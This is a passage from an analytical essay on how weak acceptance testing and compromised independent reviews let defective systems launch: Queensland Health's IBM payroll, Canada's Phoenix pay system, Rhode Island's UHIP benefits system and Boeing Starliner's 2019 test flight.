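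In June 2009 the state tried to end the dispute by agreeing to a contract amendment, Change 184, which gave IBM another A$9 million and was supposed to settle the scope. At least six more amendments followed, and the state once paid IBM specifically to correct major defects. By the middle of that year IBM had agreed to fix any problem that affected net pay, but it did not concede that the contract required it to. Dymock estimated that between half and three-quarters of these problems needed a code change.

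Queensland Health told Cowan to disregard IBM's table. His testers worked with people who knew the pay rules, ran real pay scenarios and checked whether the results were right. This validated the software, whereas testing against the table would have verified it against an incomplete specification. IBM was right that testers normally trace each failure to a requirement, and without that step it was hard to say who should pay for the repair. But Chesterman concluded that tests based on the table would have missed a great many of the defects that affected pay.

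### How the system left testing

The system started round 3 in May 2009 with many major defects still open, which violated the entry condition. Six days later the Project Board, which oversaw the work, agreed to "disregard all current language" about severities and defects. From then on, the board would ask only whether a problem had to be solved before launch.

The condition for starting the next round was that no showstopper or major defects remained "or as determined by the Project Board". In July a working group from Queensland Health, IBM and CorpTech regraded a number of major defects as minor. The briefing that reported this gave the group's agreement as the only reason. James Brown of CorpTech, who co-wrote the briefing, told the inquiry that he had been satisfied by who took part. SAP reviewed the project in September and found that the parties had even downgraded showstoppers to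 minor defects to get the system into round 4. The board let that round begin with 11 major defects open.

In December IBM gave notice that it would miss its 18 December deadline because it could not meet the ban on major defects. On 24 December a further amendment, Change 208, replaced the ban with an exit condition that allowed any number of major defects as long as there was a "comprehensive management plan" for them. The amendment also deemed the system to have passed, much as the Post Office and Pathway had deemed Horizon accepted. The board confirmed the exit around 22 January 2010, days before the date of Cowan's final report, which listed 26 known showstopper and major defects.

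Janette Jones, who ran the payroll office, complained on 12 January that the plan contained far more defects than she had expected. She later told the inquiry that nobody had analysed some of them. Her staff would have to carry out most of the workarounds by hand every fortnight, and according to a February status report, there might not be enough time.

IBM and CorpTech both had seats on the Project Board, so IBM, the supplier, helped decide whether its own work could leave testing, alongside officials who had promised a launch date. The testers could only advise. Manfield accepted that a board may regrade a defect if it considers the case properly and documents its reasons, but he pointed out that a defect with a workaround still needs fixing. He objected to the conditions being dealt with all together instead of one by one.

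Once testing has begun, people responsible for the launch date should be able to propose a change to an exit condition but not approve it. In Queensland, the decision could have gone to a senior official outside the project, who would first have heard from the testers and payroll staff. IBM did not need a vote, because the condition existed to protect the state. The official might still have agreed to the change, especially if they feared LATTICE was about to fail. But they would have had to approve a list of defects with a reason for accepting each, and the original condition would have stayed on record beside the new one.

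### Speed tests, and a comparison nobody ran

The contract also required a performance test in which the main Sunday payroll run had to finish within 8 hours and the Monday run within 6. IBM had to pass it before one of the contract amendments could take effect, which gave the state a strong position if IBM failed.

In a test on 28 November 2008, the payroll run took 10 hours and 40 minutes for about 59,000 employees and 758,000 records, although the criteria called for 70,000 employees and a million pay calculations. By 10 December the Sunday run took 8 hours and 34 minutes, but the Monday run still took more than 10 hours. A steering committee decided that IBM had passed "half" of the gate, and two weeks later recommended letting IBM proceed. Chesterman called the failure to enforce the condition "a grave error", because the state could have used it to renegotiate the whole project.

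A full parallel run would have been a more useful test for employees. In such a run, the old and new systems calculate everyone's pay for the same fortnight, and staff investigate each difference. Manfield noted that the project had decided early not to do this and had not reconsidered as defects accumulated. The acceptance testers checked pay results for only a sample of scenarios.

In a parallel run, a difference between the two systems' results would not always have meant that the new system was wrong, because LATTICE could not handle some of the more complex awards without manual work. A run for a single fortnight would also have missed errors in retrospective changes, such as a correction to a shift worked two weeks earlier. Those changes caused much of the trouble after launch, so a useful comparison would have needed at least two consecutive pay periods.

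### The decision to launch

By early 2010 the managers feared LATTICE more than the new system. If LATTICE failed, Queensland Health might be unable to pay anyone, and no supplier would fix it. In February the project's formal response to Cowan said that delay was at least as risky as going ahead. A risk assessment on 1 March also recommended going ahead, though it warned that errors could build up from one pay run to the next until the payroll became unworkable. It listed staff exhaustion and the difficulty of renegotiating with IBM among the reasons against delay. Margaret Berenyi, who headed CorpTech, added that waiting would cost about A$1 million a month.

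The fear that LATTICE would fail had some basis. An outside consultant had rated that risk as high in 2007, and new pay agreements kept making the old system harder to maintain. But CorpTech staff had kept it running for almost two years without the supplier. Philip Hood, whose team did that work, said they would have continued if the launch had been delayed. Jones thought LATTICE could possibly have lasted another six months, but expected fixing the new system to take closer to two years. Chesterman found that nobody had given serious enough thought to extending support for LATTICE, and that the board had decided before it met.

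The board met by telephone at 7 am on 14 March and approved the launch. The board's paper stated that "predefined criteria have been met". Tony Price, who directed the project team inside Queensland Health, later explained that by then "we could not say 'no' any more", because the project had either met each criterion or mitigated the risk. Amending the criteria had removed the board's clearest ground for refusing.

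Manfield described the attitude as "Plan A or die". In evidence quoted in iTnews' *QLD Govt contributed to payroll project 'death spiral'*, he blamed the state's poor decisions for pushing an immature system through unsatisfactory test cycles to meet a deadline.

### Wrong pay, and what it cost

The first pay run, on 24 March, went fairly well because it contained no retrospective changes. These began with the second run in April, when Workbrain slowed down and errors between the two products accumulated faster than staff could clear them. Workbrain sometimes reported that it had sent a roster for payment when it had not, or the reverse. Payroll staff could not tell which messages were correct, so they submitted rosters repeatedly, which slowed the system further. When users created two urgent payment files in the same second, SAP gave both the same identifier and processed only one. CorpTech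 could not finish the third run until it brought in two SAP specialists.

By late May the state had logged about 2,800 problems with the system and the payroll office's procedures, and about 1,000 were still open. The payroll office grew from 650 full-time staff to 1,010 by May 2012.

Most of the money went on running the payroll rather than building it. The replacement was originally estimated at around A$6 million, and even with the A$9 million from Change 184 and the later amendments, IBM's work cost far less than what followed. The A$181 million forecast was for the abandoned programme across government. Chesterman cites an estimate of about A$1.2 billion over the next eight years for a payroll that needed roughly 1,000 people to process each fortnight's pay. Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* gives A$1.25 billion as the project's total cost, so it is unclear how much of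 the estimate had already been spent.

IBM accepted that the system had bugs at launch but denied there was reliable evidence that coding errors had caused the wrong pay. It blamed "non-system" causes, and there were several. Queensland Health had just moved roster processing from individual hospitals to regional centres, where staff did not know the employees or their managers' abbreviations. Managers sent in rosters late or not at all. Staff with complaints overwhelmed the payroll office, partly because of a reported promise to correct errors within 24 hours.

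Chesterman agreed that these things made matters worse but found that the software had contributed materially. The repair records support him. By July 2013 the state had fixed 456 system faults that, according to the CorpTech manager responsible, did not come from new or changed requirements. Another 265 faults that did not depend on missing requirements were still open. IBM had also needed to bring in Workbrain specialists from Canada to help with the system it had built.

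He was at least as hard on the state, whose officials had let the scope drift, ignored the testers and failed to use their rights under the contract. He held the Project Board primarily responsible for the launch, and wrote that public servants "from Director-General down" had failed to act in the public's interest. Two senior managers lost their jobs, although one, Michael Kalimnios, had tried since 2008 to get his superiors to reconsider the contract. The inquiry also found that the state should never have appointed IBM (iTnews, *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry*).

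### The release of IBM

Although the system had launched, acceptance under the contract still required three successful pay runs with no showstopper or major defects by 30 April 2010. IBM missed the date. The state withheld payment, and in June it formally asked IBM to show why the state should not terminate the contract. The state's lawyers, Mallesons, advised that its position was strong and IBM's was weak, and told it to work out what its claim was worth before settling.

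Ministers chose to negotiate anyway in July, mainly because they worried that the payroll would fail without IBM. The consultants KPMG had advised against breaking with IBM until the state had secured the specialists it needed, eight of whom were critical. That concern was reasonable, but Chesterman considered other risks that officials listed for ministers to be no more than conjecture.

The state had hired a second law firm to lead the talks. On 19 August Malcolm Grierson, the senior official in charge of the contract, met IBM without the firm's negotiator and agreed on the outline of a settlement. Brown briefed the negotiator afterwards, and the negotiator's note lists about A$3.55 million in payments to IBM and no damages. Grierson had removed a claim of A$12 million for part of the state's losses from an earlier draft of its terms because he thought the figure was too low.

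About 94 significant defects needed repair at the time of the agreement of 22 September 2010. IBM agreed to fix 35 priority items by 31 October, to fix any showstoppers that arose, and to help hand over support. In return, the state would release IBM from all claims, including claims over undiscovered defects. The release applied only if there were no showstoppers and no uncorrected material breach of the new agreement. Major defects could remain open, as the exit condition from the previous December had also allowed. IBM completed the work, and CorpTech took over the system with its remaining faults.

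Chesterman concluded in 2013 that the state could no longer seek damages from IBM for breach of contract. The state sued anyway that December. Two years later, the Supreme Court of Queensland ruled that the 2010 release barred the state's claim.

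## Phoenix and Rhode Island's benefits system: independent reviewers who did not stop the launch

Queensland's testers could only advise a board on which the supplier had a seat. Two other governments also paid outside firms to review large systems, then launched them in 2016 despite the reviewers' warnings of trouble. Canada's federal government moved its employees to a new payroll system, Phoenix, in February and April. In September, the US state of Rhode Island launched a system that decides who gets food assistance, child care subsidies and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

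### How Phoenix reached its launch

Phoenix replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs the federal payroll, managed the project and in 2011 hired IBM to adapt a commercial product. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) is the fullest account of what went wrong. Auditors analysed the emails of ten of the department's senior executives for it.

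In spring 2012 IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost C$274 million. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves federal spending, had approved C$155 million three years earlier. The three executives who ran the project worked with IBM to shrink it to fit the budget, and the department did not consider asking for more money. The executives removed or deferred more than 100 important pay functions, decided not to test some functions, and assigned fewer people to the work. They also cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

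One of the missing functions was retroactive pay, which the government owes, for example, to an employee who has been filling in for a superior. The executives planned to add the missing functions after all 101 departments had moved to Phoenix. Until then, staff would have to do much of this work by hand. Yet the government expected to save about C$70 million a year, largely by employing fewer pay advisors, the specialists who process pay. The executives did not revisit that figure after they cut the functions.

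The department had listed 984 functions that advisors would need at launch, and the auditors reviewed 111 of them. Thirty were missing when departments began to use the system. Of the other 81, 20 per cent, or about 16, had failed the department's tests, and the department never retested them. Roughly 46 of the 111 functions, or 41 per cent, were therefore missing or had failed their last test. If the sample was typical, the full list contained around 400 such functions.

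The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole, and it did not finish user acceptance testing. It invited pay advisors from only six departments and agencies to take part. Four of the six told the auditors that the criteria for passing a test were unclear and that results were recorded subjectively.

A pilot might have made up for some of this. The plan was to try Phoenix in one department while the old system kept processing everyone's pay, so that mistakes would not affect what anyone was paid. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because critical functions had major defects and the system was unstable, and they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch. Given those defects, they should have delayed the government-wide launch until they could run the pilot.

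The buyers of Horizon and of Queensland's payroll had at least signed documents deeming their systems to have passed. In Canada, nobody recorded the decision to go ahead with Phoenix, although the project's requirements called for a record. The auditors concluded that the executives had in effect decided by carrying on.

The first 34 departments switched to Phoenix on 24 February 2016 and the other 67 on 21 April. In the pay issued on 6 April, between the two waves, 30 per cent of employees had errors. The auditors calculated that figure later, so the executives may not have known it, but the seven-month gap originally planned between the waves would have given them a good chance of finding out. In the pay issued on 19 April 2017, about 51 per cent of employees had errors. By the end of that June, overpayments and underpayments worth more than C$520 million were outstanding, and employees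 were waiting on more than 494,500 pay requests.

Staffing was also part of the problem. The department had centralised the pay work of 46 departments in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where many of the advisors were new to the job. It expected each advisor to handle 200 employees' files before Phoenix and 400 after it, but in July 2015 they could each manage only about 150. Phoenix would have had to make them more than two and a half times as productive to reach 400, and the executives did not hire more advisors in case it fell short.

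### Two reviews, two weeks apart

The Treasury Board's secretariat advises departments to get an independent review before launching a large system. Public Services and Procurement Canada hired a firm called S.i. Systems to judge whether Phoenix was ready, and the firm concluded on 27 January 2016, four weeks before the launch, that it was.

The executives had authority over these reviewers. They helped write the interview questions and the list of interviewees, and they approved both. Everyone on the list worked on the Phoenix project, so the reviewers heard from none of the departments that would soon depend on it. The review also came too early. Testing, user training and some of the manual procedures that would stand in for missing functions were unfinished. Even so, S.i. Systems recorded significant concerns about contingency plans, security and future upgrades. Its conclusion that Phoenix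 could launch on schedule didn't follow from its findings.

The secretariat commissioned the other review itself in December 2015, after departments had raised concerns about Phoenix. It hired Gartner, an information technology consultancy, to assess whether the departments were ready for the system. The only risk Gartner rated as critical, however, was in the software. Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time, because the department responsible for it had not fully tested it and might not fix its defects before the launch. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was relatively simple, and running the old and new systems in parallel.

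The secretariat had invited the executives to take part in this review and comment on the preliminary findings. They did not join in until late January, and they launched without considering the final report. Gartner delivered that report on 11 February, 13 days before the first wave. Following its advice then would almost certainly have meant delaying the launch. The same advice would have been much easier to follow in June 2015, when the executives were deciding what to do about the pilot.

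### What reached the deputy minister

The deputy minister of Public Services and Procurement, the senior official who ran that Canadian federal department, could presumably have stopped Phoenix, but all his information about it came from the three executives.

This resulted from how the department had set up the project. The department regarded eleven committees as oversight or executive bodies. The three executives or their subordinates chaired ten of them. The eleventh was a committee of external advisers, but the executives sat on it and relayed its advice to the deputy minister themselves. The department's internal auditors could have reported to him directly. They planned four audits of Phoenix, according to the department's files, but carried out none.

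On 18 February, a week after Gartner delivered its report, the executives told the deputy minister that everything was ready for launch. They left the significant problems they knew about out of their briefing papers and did not tell him about the risks Gartner had found. The Auditor General doubted that the executives fully understood how bad things were, so they may have misjudged the warnings rather than hidden them, but either way the deputy minister was left uninformed.

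Other departments knew more but had no formal way to act on it. By late January, 14 departments and agencies, including some of the largest, had told Public Services and Procurement Canada that they had significant concerns, among them incomplete and unsuccessful testing. On 29 January its representatives told more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers that Phoenix had more than 100 outstanding defects but that staff could work around them by hand. They also warned that there was too little money and too few pay advisors to keep the old system running in the meantime. Each deputy minister was responsible for paying their own staff, but they could not formally challenge the decision because the meeting was an advisory forum.

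### Rhode Island's resident reviewer

Rhode Island hired the consulting firm Deloitte in January 2013 to build the Unified Health Infrastructure Project (UHIP). The first phase, a health insurance marketplace, opened that October. The second phase was to add food assistance, cash aid, child care subsidies and long-term care. The state planned to launch it in July 2015, but postponed it by a year and then by another 60 days.

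Federal grants covered about 87 per cent of the project's costs, and the federal funders required the state to hire an IV&V contractor. The state hired CSG Government Solutions, which had cost $8.2 million by April 2017, about 2 per cent of the total, according to the Rhode Island Office of the Auditor General's *UHIP/RIBridges and HealthSource RI Project Costs* (2017).

S.i. Systems and Gartner each reviewed Phoenix once, near the end. CSG, which the state paid to check UHIP's software, stayed with the project, attending meetings, reading samples of Deloitte's code and reporting every month. The state's auditors found that CSG had repeatedly warned of deficiencies and had kept raising concerns about late test cases and inadequate user acceptance testing, but they could not tell how the project's leaders had dealt with these warnings. They saw no specific use of CSG's data or of the user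 acceptance testing results in the papers that supported acceptance of, and payment for, Deloitte's work.

The auditors had raised this before the launch. Their audit for the year to June 2015, summarised in the Rhode Island Office of the Auditor General's *Audit Summary* (April 2016), included a finding about how the state was managing UHIP. The state did not have to resolve the finding before going live.

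CSG's summary ratings were milder than its warnings. The month before the launch, it rated the risks to quality, cost and schedule as low, which it defined as "on-track, only minor issues", and the risk to scope as moderate, according to its report on the launch month, *Monthly IV&V Assessment* (Riippi, 2016). It raised the quality risk to moderate only in September, after many faults had begun to affect the delivery of benefits. Anyone who read only the summary page before the launch would have found little reason to stop it.

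CSG's definition of quality may be part of the explanation. It covered compliance with the design, the number of defects and whether the project team followed its own procedures, all of which is mostly verification. A project can score well on all three while its caseworkers cannot get food assistance to a family on time.

CSG's detailed log was less reassuring. In its ninth code review, CSG had found empty functions, disabled code that developers had not removed, and notes marking where they still meant to add code. It closed these findings on 12 September, the day before the launch, without recording any fixes. Its next review, due in mid-November, would look at the code in live use.

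After the launch, CSG found a more serious problem. Faults that Deloitte had fixed during user acceptance testing and a pilot were reappearing in the live system, some in identical form. CSG rated the problem high and concluded that Deloitte had not fully carried the fixes over. The tests had therefore been run on a better system than the one the public got, and a buyer could not have learned this from the test reports.

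### The federal warnings

By early September, the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees food assistance, was much less reassured than CSG. On 2 September its regional administrator, Kurt Messner, wrote to the director of the state's Department of Human Services that the system had "a number of high-level defects" and that staff were not ready. He warned of likely consequences, including late benefits and more payment errors, and wrote that the department would be going ahead "at its own risk". In a second letter, on 6 September, the agency called the state's transition plan "inadequate and unacceptable" and said that the launch would break federal rules. The Providence Journal obtained the letters, and its story is available in Government Technology as *Federal Regulators Warned RI Not to Launch United Health Infrastructure Project*.

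The state said in its defence that the agency had expressed concerns but "at no time did they instruct us to stop the launch". The Public's Radio reported that officials also cited what they called the success of early pilots. But Messner had asked for a live pilot and wrote that launching without one was "against our best advice".

The state postponed the launch once, by 60 days in June 2016, because federal officials wanted a fuller pilot, according to Rhode Island Government's *UHIP Report*, a February 2017 press release. But the state set a new date at the same time and launched when the 60 days were up, although the Food and Nutrition Service still objected. If the state had agreed to wait until a live pilot succeeded, the agency would have had a condition to enforce in September.

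The Food and Nutrition Service could also withhold money, but it was funding little of the project. By April 2017 federal food assistance funds had paid for about $2.5 million of it, or 0.6 per cent, while Medicaid had supplied 47 per cent. In January 2017 the agency refused to pay $805,197 for some contract amendments, and the state appealed. In 2018 the agency threatened to withhold another $913,830, which state officials believed Deloitte would have to cover, according to the Associated Press (2018). Both sums were small for a project that had cost more than $400 million, and the agency acted after the launch, when withholding money could still punish the state but was too late to protect anybody.

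### After the launch in Rhode Island

By October the state had acknowledged problems with about 29,000 direct deposits to elderly, blind and disabled people. Some families' food assistance cards did not refill at the start of the month, and people waited four or five hours at a regional office. The child care portal had not worked at all on launch day. The system also could not reliably remove people who no longer qualified, and in May 2017 the state expected to end Medicaid coverage for about 20,000 people once it had checked their incomes.

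The American Civil Liberties Union of Rhode Island filed two lawsuits over the launch, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Committee on Oversight reviews lawsuits about insurance, food stamps* (2018). One, filed in December 2016, was about late food assistance. A lawyer from NCLEJ, a legal group that worked on the case, said thousands of low-income households faced "imminent hunger" (NCLEJ, 2016).

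In February 2017, Governor Gina Raimondo released the state's own assessment, written by Eric Beane, her administration's chief operating officer, whom she had made acting director of human services to diagnose the problems. Beane found that Deloitte had delivered a defective system and described it too favorably, and that cabinet directors and the governor's staff had not known the full extent of the trouble during testing. Before the launch, Deloitte had reported to the administration that every major function was "green", and the state's director of information technology had signed off on that basis. Raimondo said she had repeatedly asked whether the system was ready, and that the state's chief technology officer and Deloitte had assured her it was, according to GoLocalProv's *"I am Sorry" Says Raimondo About Failed UHIP Rollout* (2017).

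An assessment by a governor's aide was likely to favour the governor. But the state's auditors, who worked for the legislature, also found that nobody had clearly held authority over the contract and that the state had too few people who understood both the benefit rules and the technology. Most importantly, much as in Canada, the head of the organisation heard about readiness from the people responsible for delivering it, while the organisation was already paying a reviewer who had a different view of the details.

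Rhode Island recovered more of its money than Queensland did. It suspended payments to Deloitte and in April 2017 negotiated a credit of $27 million, when the contract's net cost was about $207 million. The Rhode Island Government announced that by then it had halved the number of pending non-medical applications since February.

### Independence and power

IEEE 1012 describes three kinds of independence from the developer. The developers here, IBM and Deloitte, did not control the reviewers, but much of the pressure to launch came from the buyers' own managers, so a reviewer needed to be independent of them too. The table applies the three tests with that in mind and adds a fourth, whether the reviewer could delay the launch.

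| Reviewer | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Could it delay the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.i. Systems, on Phoenix | Weak: it interviewed only project staff | None: the project's executives approved its questions | Weak: the department running the project hired it | No |
| Gartner, on Phoenix | Good | Good: it worked for the secretariat | Good: the secretariat hired it | No |
| CSG, on UHIP | Fair: it read the code, but listed no caseworkers among its interviews | Good towards Deloitte, weak towards the state | Good towards Deloitte, weak towards the state | No |
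| Food and Nutrition Service, on UHIP | Good | Good | Good | By 60 days in June 2016, but not in September |

CSG's independence is the hardest to judge. Deloitte had no apparent power over it, so it would probably pass a conventional test of independence. But four days before the launch, CSG cut its rating of an unfinished security audit from high to low "per State direction", also citing other security checks. Those checks had taken place, and the lower rating may have been right, but a client should not direct an independent reviewer's ratings. CSG's September report also ends with a form for state officials to approve its contents, and the state had funded CSG's work only until December. Of the 13 people CSG interviewed in September, seven worked for Deloitte and the other six were state technology or project staff.

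The more independent reviewers seem to have given better information. Gartner and the Food and Nutrition Service, the two furthest from the projects, gave the clearest warnings. S.i. Systems endorsed the Phoenix launch, and CSG's last risk ratings before the Rhode Island launch were mostly low. This is the pattern one would expect, though four reviewers are too few to prove anything.

The independent reviews did not change either launch decision. Gartner's report never reached the deputy minister. In Rhode Island, a senior official received the warning in writing a week and a half before the launch, but her department launched anyway.

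After Phoenix, the Auditor General recommended that the secretariat carry out mandatory independent reviews of large projects at each decision to proceed and report the conclusions to the responsible deputy minister, and the secretariat agreed. This would have dealt with the failings of the S.i. Systems review. It might also have stopped Phoenix, since a deputy minister who had read Gartner's report would have found it hard to accept that everything was ready. It would have done less for Rhode Island, unless the warnings had bypassed the director and reached the governor. Raimondo later said, with the benefit of hindsight, that she would never have let the project go forward had she known in September what she knew by February.

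Hawaii law requires the state's chief information officer to send IV&V reports to the legislature within ten days of receiving them, as the Hawaii Office of Enterprise Technology Services (2025) did with one on a health department system. In Rhode Island, senior legislators were still asking for CSG's reports after the launch, according to GoLocalProv's *House UHIP Hearing Presses Roberts, DePena, DeBiase for Answers on Botched Launch*. Disclosure like Hawaii's makes a warning harder to hide, but it does not give the reviewer any say over the launch date. It may also tempt reviewers to soften their reports, and clients to ask them to.

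### The case against a veto

The obvious remedy is to let the reviewer stop the launch, but there are two serious objections.

One risk is capture, in which the reviewer comes to serve the people it is supposed to check. A veto makes this more likely because it gives everyone with a deadline a reason to pressure the reviewer. Pathway argued hardest over the severity of Horizon's faults when a single high grade could block acceptance. CSG lowered a rating at its client's direction even though the rating could not stop anything, and it's hard to believe the state would have pushed less if the rating could have blocked the launch. A reviewer that has approved several earlier stages also has a reputation to protect, and may be slow to admit that the project was in trouble all along.

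A captured reviewer with a veto is worse than one who only advises. If S.i. Systems had held a veto over Phoenix, it would have approved the launch, and the executives could then have said that an independent body had authorised it. A veto is therefore worth giving only to a reviewer who already passes the other three tests.

The other objection is that the reviewer may block useful work. People will blame a reviewer who lets a bad system through, but they rarely notice the harm done when a good system arrives a year late. A cautious reviewer can always find another defect, since every large system has some. Both governments also had reason to avoid delay. They were replacing decades-old software, and Canada's officials said they lacked the money and staff to keep theirs going.

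That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the managers had helped create the problem. Canada moved pay work to Miramichi and lost many of its experienced advisors before Phoenix could take over their work. Rhode Island laid off benefits staff before its launch, which the governor later called a mistake. By the time anyone debated whether to launch, going back had become expensive. A reviewer with the power to delay those earlier steps might have done more good than one who could block only the launch. It also costs less to keep experienced staff for another six months than to pay half the workforce incorrectly.

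A limited veto would largely answer both objections. Before testing begins, the buyer could write down a few conditions for launch, such as a completed pilot and a retest of every function that failed. The system could not launch until the reviewer confirmed that these conditions had been met, and the reviewer could not add new reasons to refuse. Only a senior official outside the project could overrule the reviewer, and that official would have to sign a statement of reasons, as in the arrangement suggested for Queensland. Britain has moved some way towards linking reviews to decisions. The National Infrastructure & Service Transformation Authority's *Guide to implementing integrated assurance* (2026) puts a major project's assurance reviews and approvals into a single plan.

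An official can still sign the statement and be wrong. Rhode Island's human services department was confident enough to launch despite written federal objections, so it might well have found someone to overrule a veto. A veto would more likely have helped with Phoenix. Its executives could go ahead without recording a decision or telling the deputy minister that they had cancelled the pilot because of its defects instead of fixing the system first. Under a limited veto, a senior official would have had to sign for launching a payroll for 290,000 people without a pilot, and would probably have asked why there hadn't been one.

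## Boeing Starliner: milestones passed without a full test of the flight

Boeing was building a capsule called Starliner for NASA to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA could withhold payment and refuse to put a crew aboard, which gave it much more power than the outside reviewers who could not stop the launch of Phoenix or of Rhode Island's benefits system. Even so, Starliner made its first flight, without a crew, in December 2019 before anyone had tested the mission from end to end on the ground. Controllers had to intervene twice to avoid losing the capsule.

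### What a milestone had to show

In September 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion. The companies would design and own their spacecraft, and NASA would certify them and then buy flights. NASA paid for development only as each company completed milestones. Its *Boeing Commercial Crew Transportation Capability Contract* has an appendix titled "Milestone Acceptance Criteria and Payment Schedule", so each milestone was a small acceptance decision. Each milestone built on the one before, an approach that the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) calls "incremental acceptance".

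According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016), Boeing had 23 milestones at first and 34 by June 2016, partly because NASA and Boeing had split three of them, which let Boeing collect part of the payment for a milestone before finishing all the work. By then Boeing had completed 15 and was due up to $1.067 billion. Thirteen of the 15 were reviews or reports, in which engineers examined designs, plans or hazards and judged whether the work could continue. After the design reviews of 2015, NASA let Boeing proceed with many items unfinished, including bringing more technical expertise to its reviews.

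In December 2015 Boeing passed another milestone, one that sounds like the test it later turned out to have missed. It demonstrated that its flight software could carry out a mission by itself, from launch through docking to the return from orbit. But the demonstration covered a nominal mission, in which nothing goes wrong, and took place four years before the flight. NASA later required software upgrades and added three milestones for them. The early pass was therefore weak evidence about the code that eventually went into use, as it was in Queensland, where IBM never repeated its full system test.

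Boeing also had to show that Starliner met each of NASA's requirements. It did this through verification closure notices, which explain in writing how an analysis, inspection, test or demonstration has satisfied a requirement. Some requirements could therefore be met by analysis alone. Boeing needed 597 notices for the first flight and had completed 67 per cent of them by August 2019. NASA's commercial crew office had about 360 staff to review this material from both companies, only slightly more than it had originally planned for one company.

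Boeing's milestones included a review of its readiness for the test flight, but not the flight itself. NASA had not originally required an uncrewed flight, but both companies offered one, and Boeing's became part of its contract.

### A clock eleven hours wrong

Starliner launched on an Atlas V rocket on 20 December 2019. After separating from the rocket, it was supposed to carry out several manoeuvres according to a mission timer, which it set from the rocket's clock. The rocket sets the correct time only in the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. Because of a coding error, Starliner read the clock too early, nearly 11 hours before launch, according to NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020).

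Starliner had to fire its engines within an hour of launch to reach orbit, but its timer was 11 hours wrong. The guidance software could not calculate when to make the burn, and the engines did not fire on time. The capsule fired its thrusters far too much, used up a lot of propellant and entered the wrong orbit, and ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). An intermittent radio link made it harder for controllers to send commands. They regained control but had to cancel the docking.

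The timer fault prompted Boeing and NASA to look for other coding errors that could affect the rest of the flight. They found one in the sequence for discarding the service module, which Starliner sheds before re-entering the atmosphere. The software translated that sequence wrongly for the module's propulsion controller. Engineers corrected the code during the flight, and the capsule landed in New Mexico on 22 December. If the timer had worked, they would have had no particular reason to look, and the second fault might have destroyed the capsule on its way home.

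The flight directly exposed only the first of these faults, though it arguably served its purpose, which was to find faults with nobody aboard. It was an expensive way to find an error that a simulation could have shown, and Boeing could easily have lost the capsule.

### Why the separate tests passed

Boeing had tested the mission in segments. It had not run an end-to-end test before the flight, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). In February 2020 the company acknowledged that its software tests had not been full and adequate, as WKMG's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner’s botched first spaceflight* (2020) notes.

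Engineers have good reasons to test in segments. They can repeat a short test many times while they fix a fault, whereas a full run can take days. When mission teams rehearsed Starliner's second flight in April 2021, they began 26 hours before the simulated launch, and preparations for undocking alone took 32 hours, according to SciTechDaily.

When a flight is tested in segments, engineers have to supply the starting conditions for each one. Imagine two tests of a capsule with Starliner's timer fault. The first runs from the countdown until the capsule leaves the rocket, and it passes if the separation is clean. The second starts just after separation and passes if the engines fire on time. To begin it, engineers set the timer to the correct value for that point in the flight.

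The first test passes even though the software reads the wrong time, because nothing depends on the timer before the test ends. The engines depend on the timer in the second test, which also passes because the engineers set the timer correctly just beforehand. Nobody has checked that the first segment leaves the timer set correctly for the second.

In an end-to-end run, the wrong time would carry over from the countdown and the engines would fail to fire. But the run would have to start before Starliner read the rocket's clock, about 11 hours before launch. A simulation that began at liftoff, with the clock already correct, could have missed the fault. A run as long as the 2021 rehearsal would have included the clock reading. A less demanding option would have been to save the software's state at the end of each segment and start the next segment from it.

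A longer run would not necessarily have caught the second fault. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reports that Boeing tested the software against a flawed emulator, a stand-in that imitates the hardware, instead of the real service module. Software can pass such a test however long it runs. To catch both faults, Boeing needed a complete run with either the real module or an accurate emulator.

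### The joint review, and NASA's own part

A joint NASA and Boeing team had identified 61 corrective actions by March 2020, and by July it had made 80 recommendations. As NASASpaceflight and Universe Today's *NASA has a Pretty Big Checklist for Boeing to Fix on Starliner* list them, they fell into five groups:

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Testing and simulation | 21 |
| Software requirements | 10 |
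| Processes and operations | 35 |
| Changes to the software | 7 |
| Organisation and hardware | 7 |

Only seven of the 80 recommendations were changes to Starliner's software. One testing recommendation was to run an end-to-end test before every flight. The full list is secret because it contains proprietary information, according to Gizmodo, so outsiders cannot check how well Boeing carried out the recommendations. NASA and Boeing announced in June 2021 that they had closed every action, according to AIAA's *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (2021).

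The joint team found that Boeing's tests had missed both defects "despite their detectability", and that Boeing's quality processes had offered numerous chances to find them. NASA had missed them too. In 2016 NASA planned for its independent verification and validation centre to review subcontractors' test plans and methods. Reviewers reading those plans one by one might not have noticed that nobody had planned a test of the whole mission.

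In March 2020 NASA said it would improve its independent checking of software and its insight into Boeing's work. It also promised to reassess the hazard reports that relied on software controls, audit the scripts used in tests, and station its own staff with Boeing's software team. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, concluded that the agency had not overseen Boeing closely enough, according to Engadget. Kathy Lueders, the head of human spaceflight, said the flight had shown the potential for "pretty pervasive software issues that we thought would've been caught".

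In January 2020 NASA's *Update on Boeing's Orbital Flight Test* suggested that NASA might relax its conditions for a crewed flight and let Starliner carry astronauts before it had docked with the station. Boeing then took a $410 million charge against its profits in case NASA required a second uncrewed flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Worries About Commercial Crew Contingency Plans as Boeing Takes Pre-Tax Charge*. In April Boeing offered to make that flight at no cost to NASA, and Starliner completed it in May 2022.

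### SpaceX under the same form of contract

If milestone payments had caused Boeing's trouble, SpaceX would probably have had similar trouble, because it had the same form of contract and the same design requirements.

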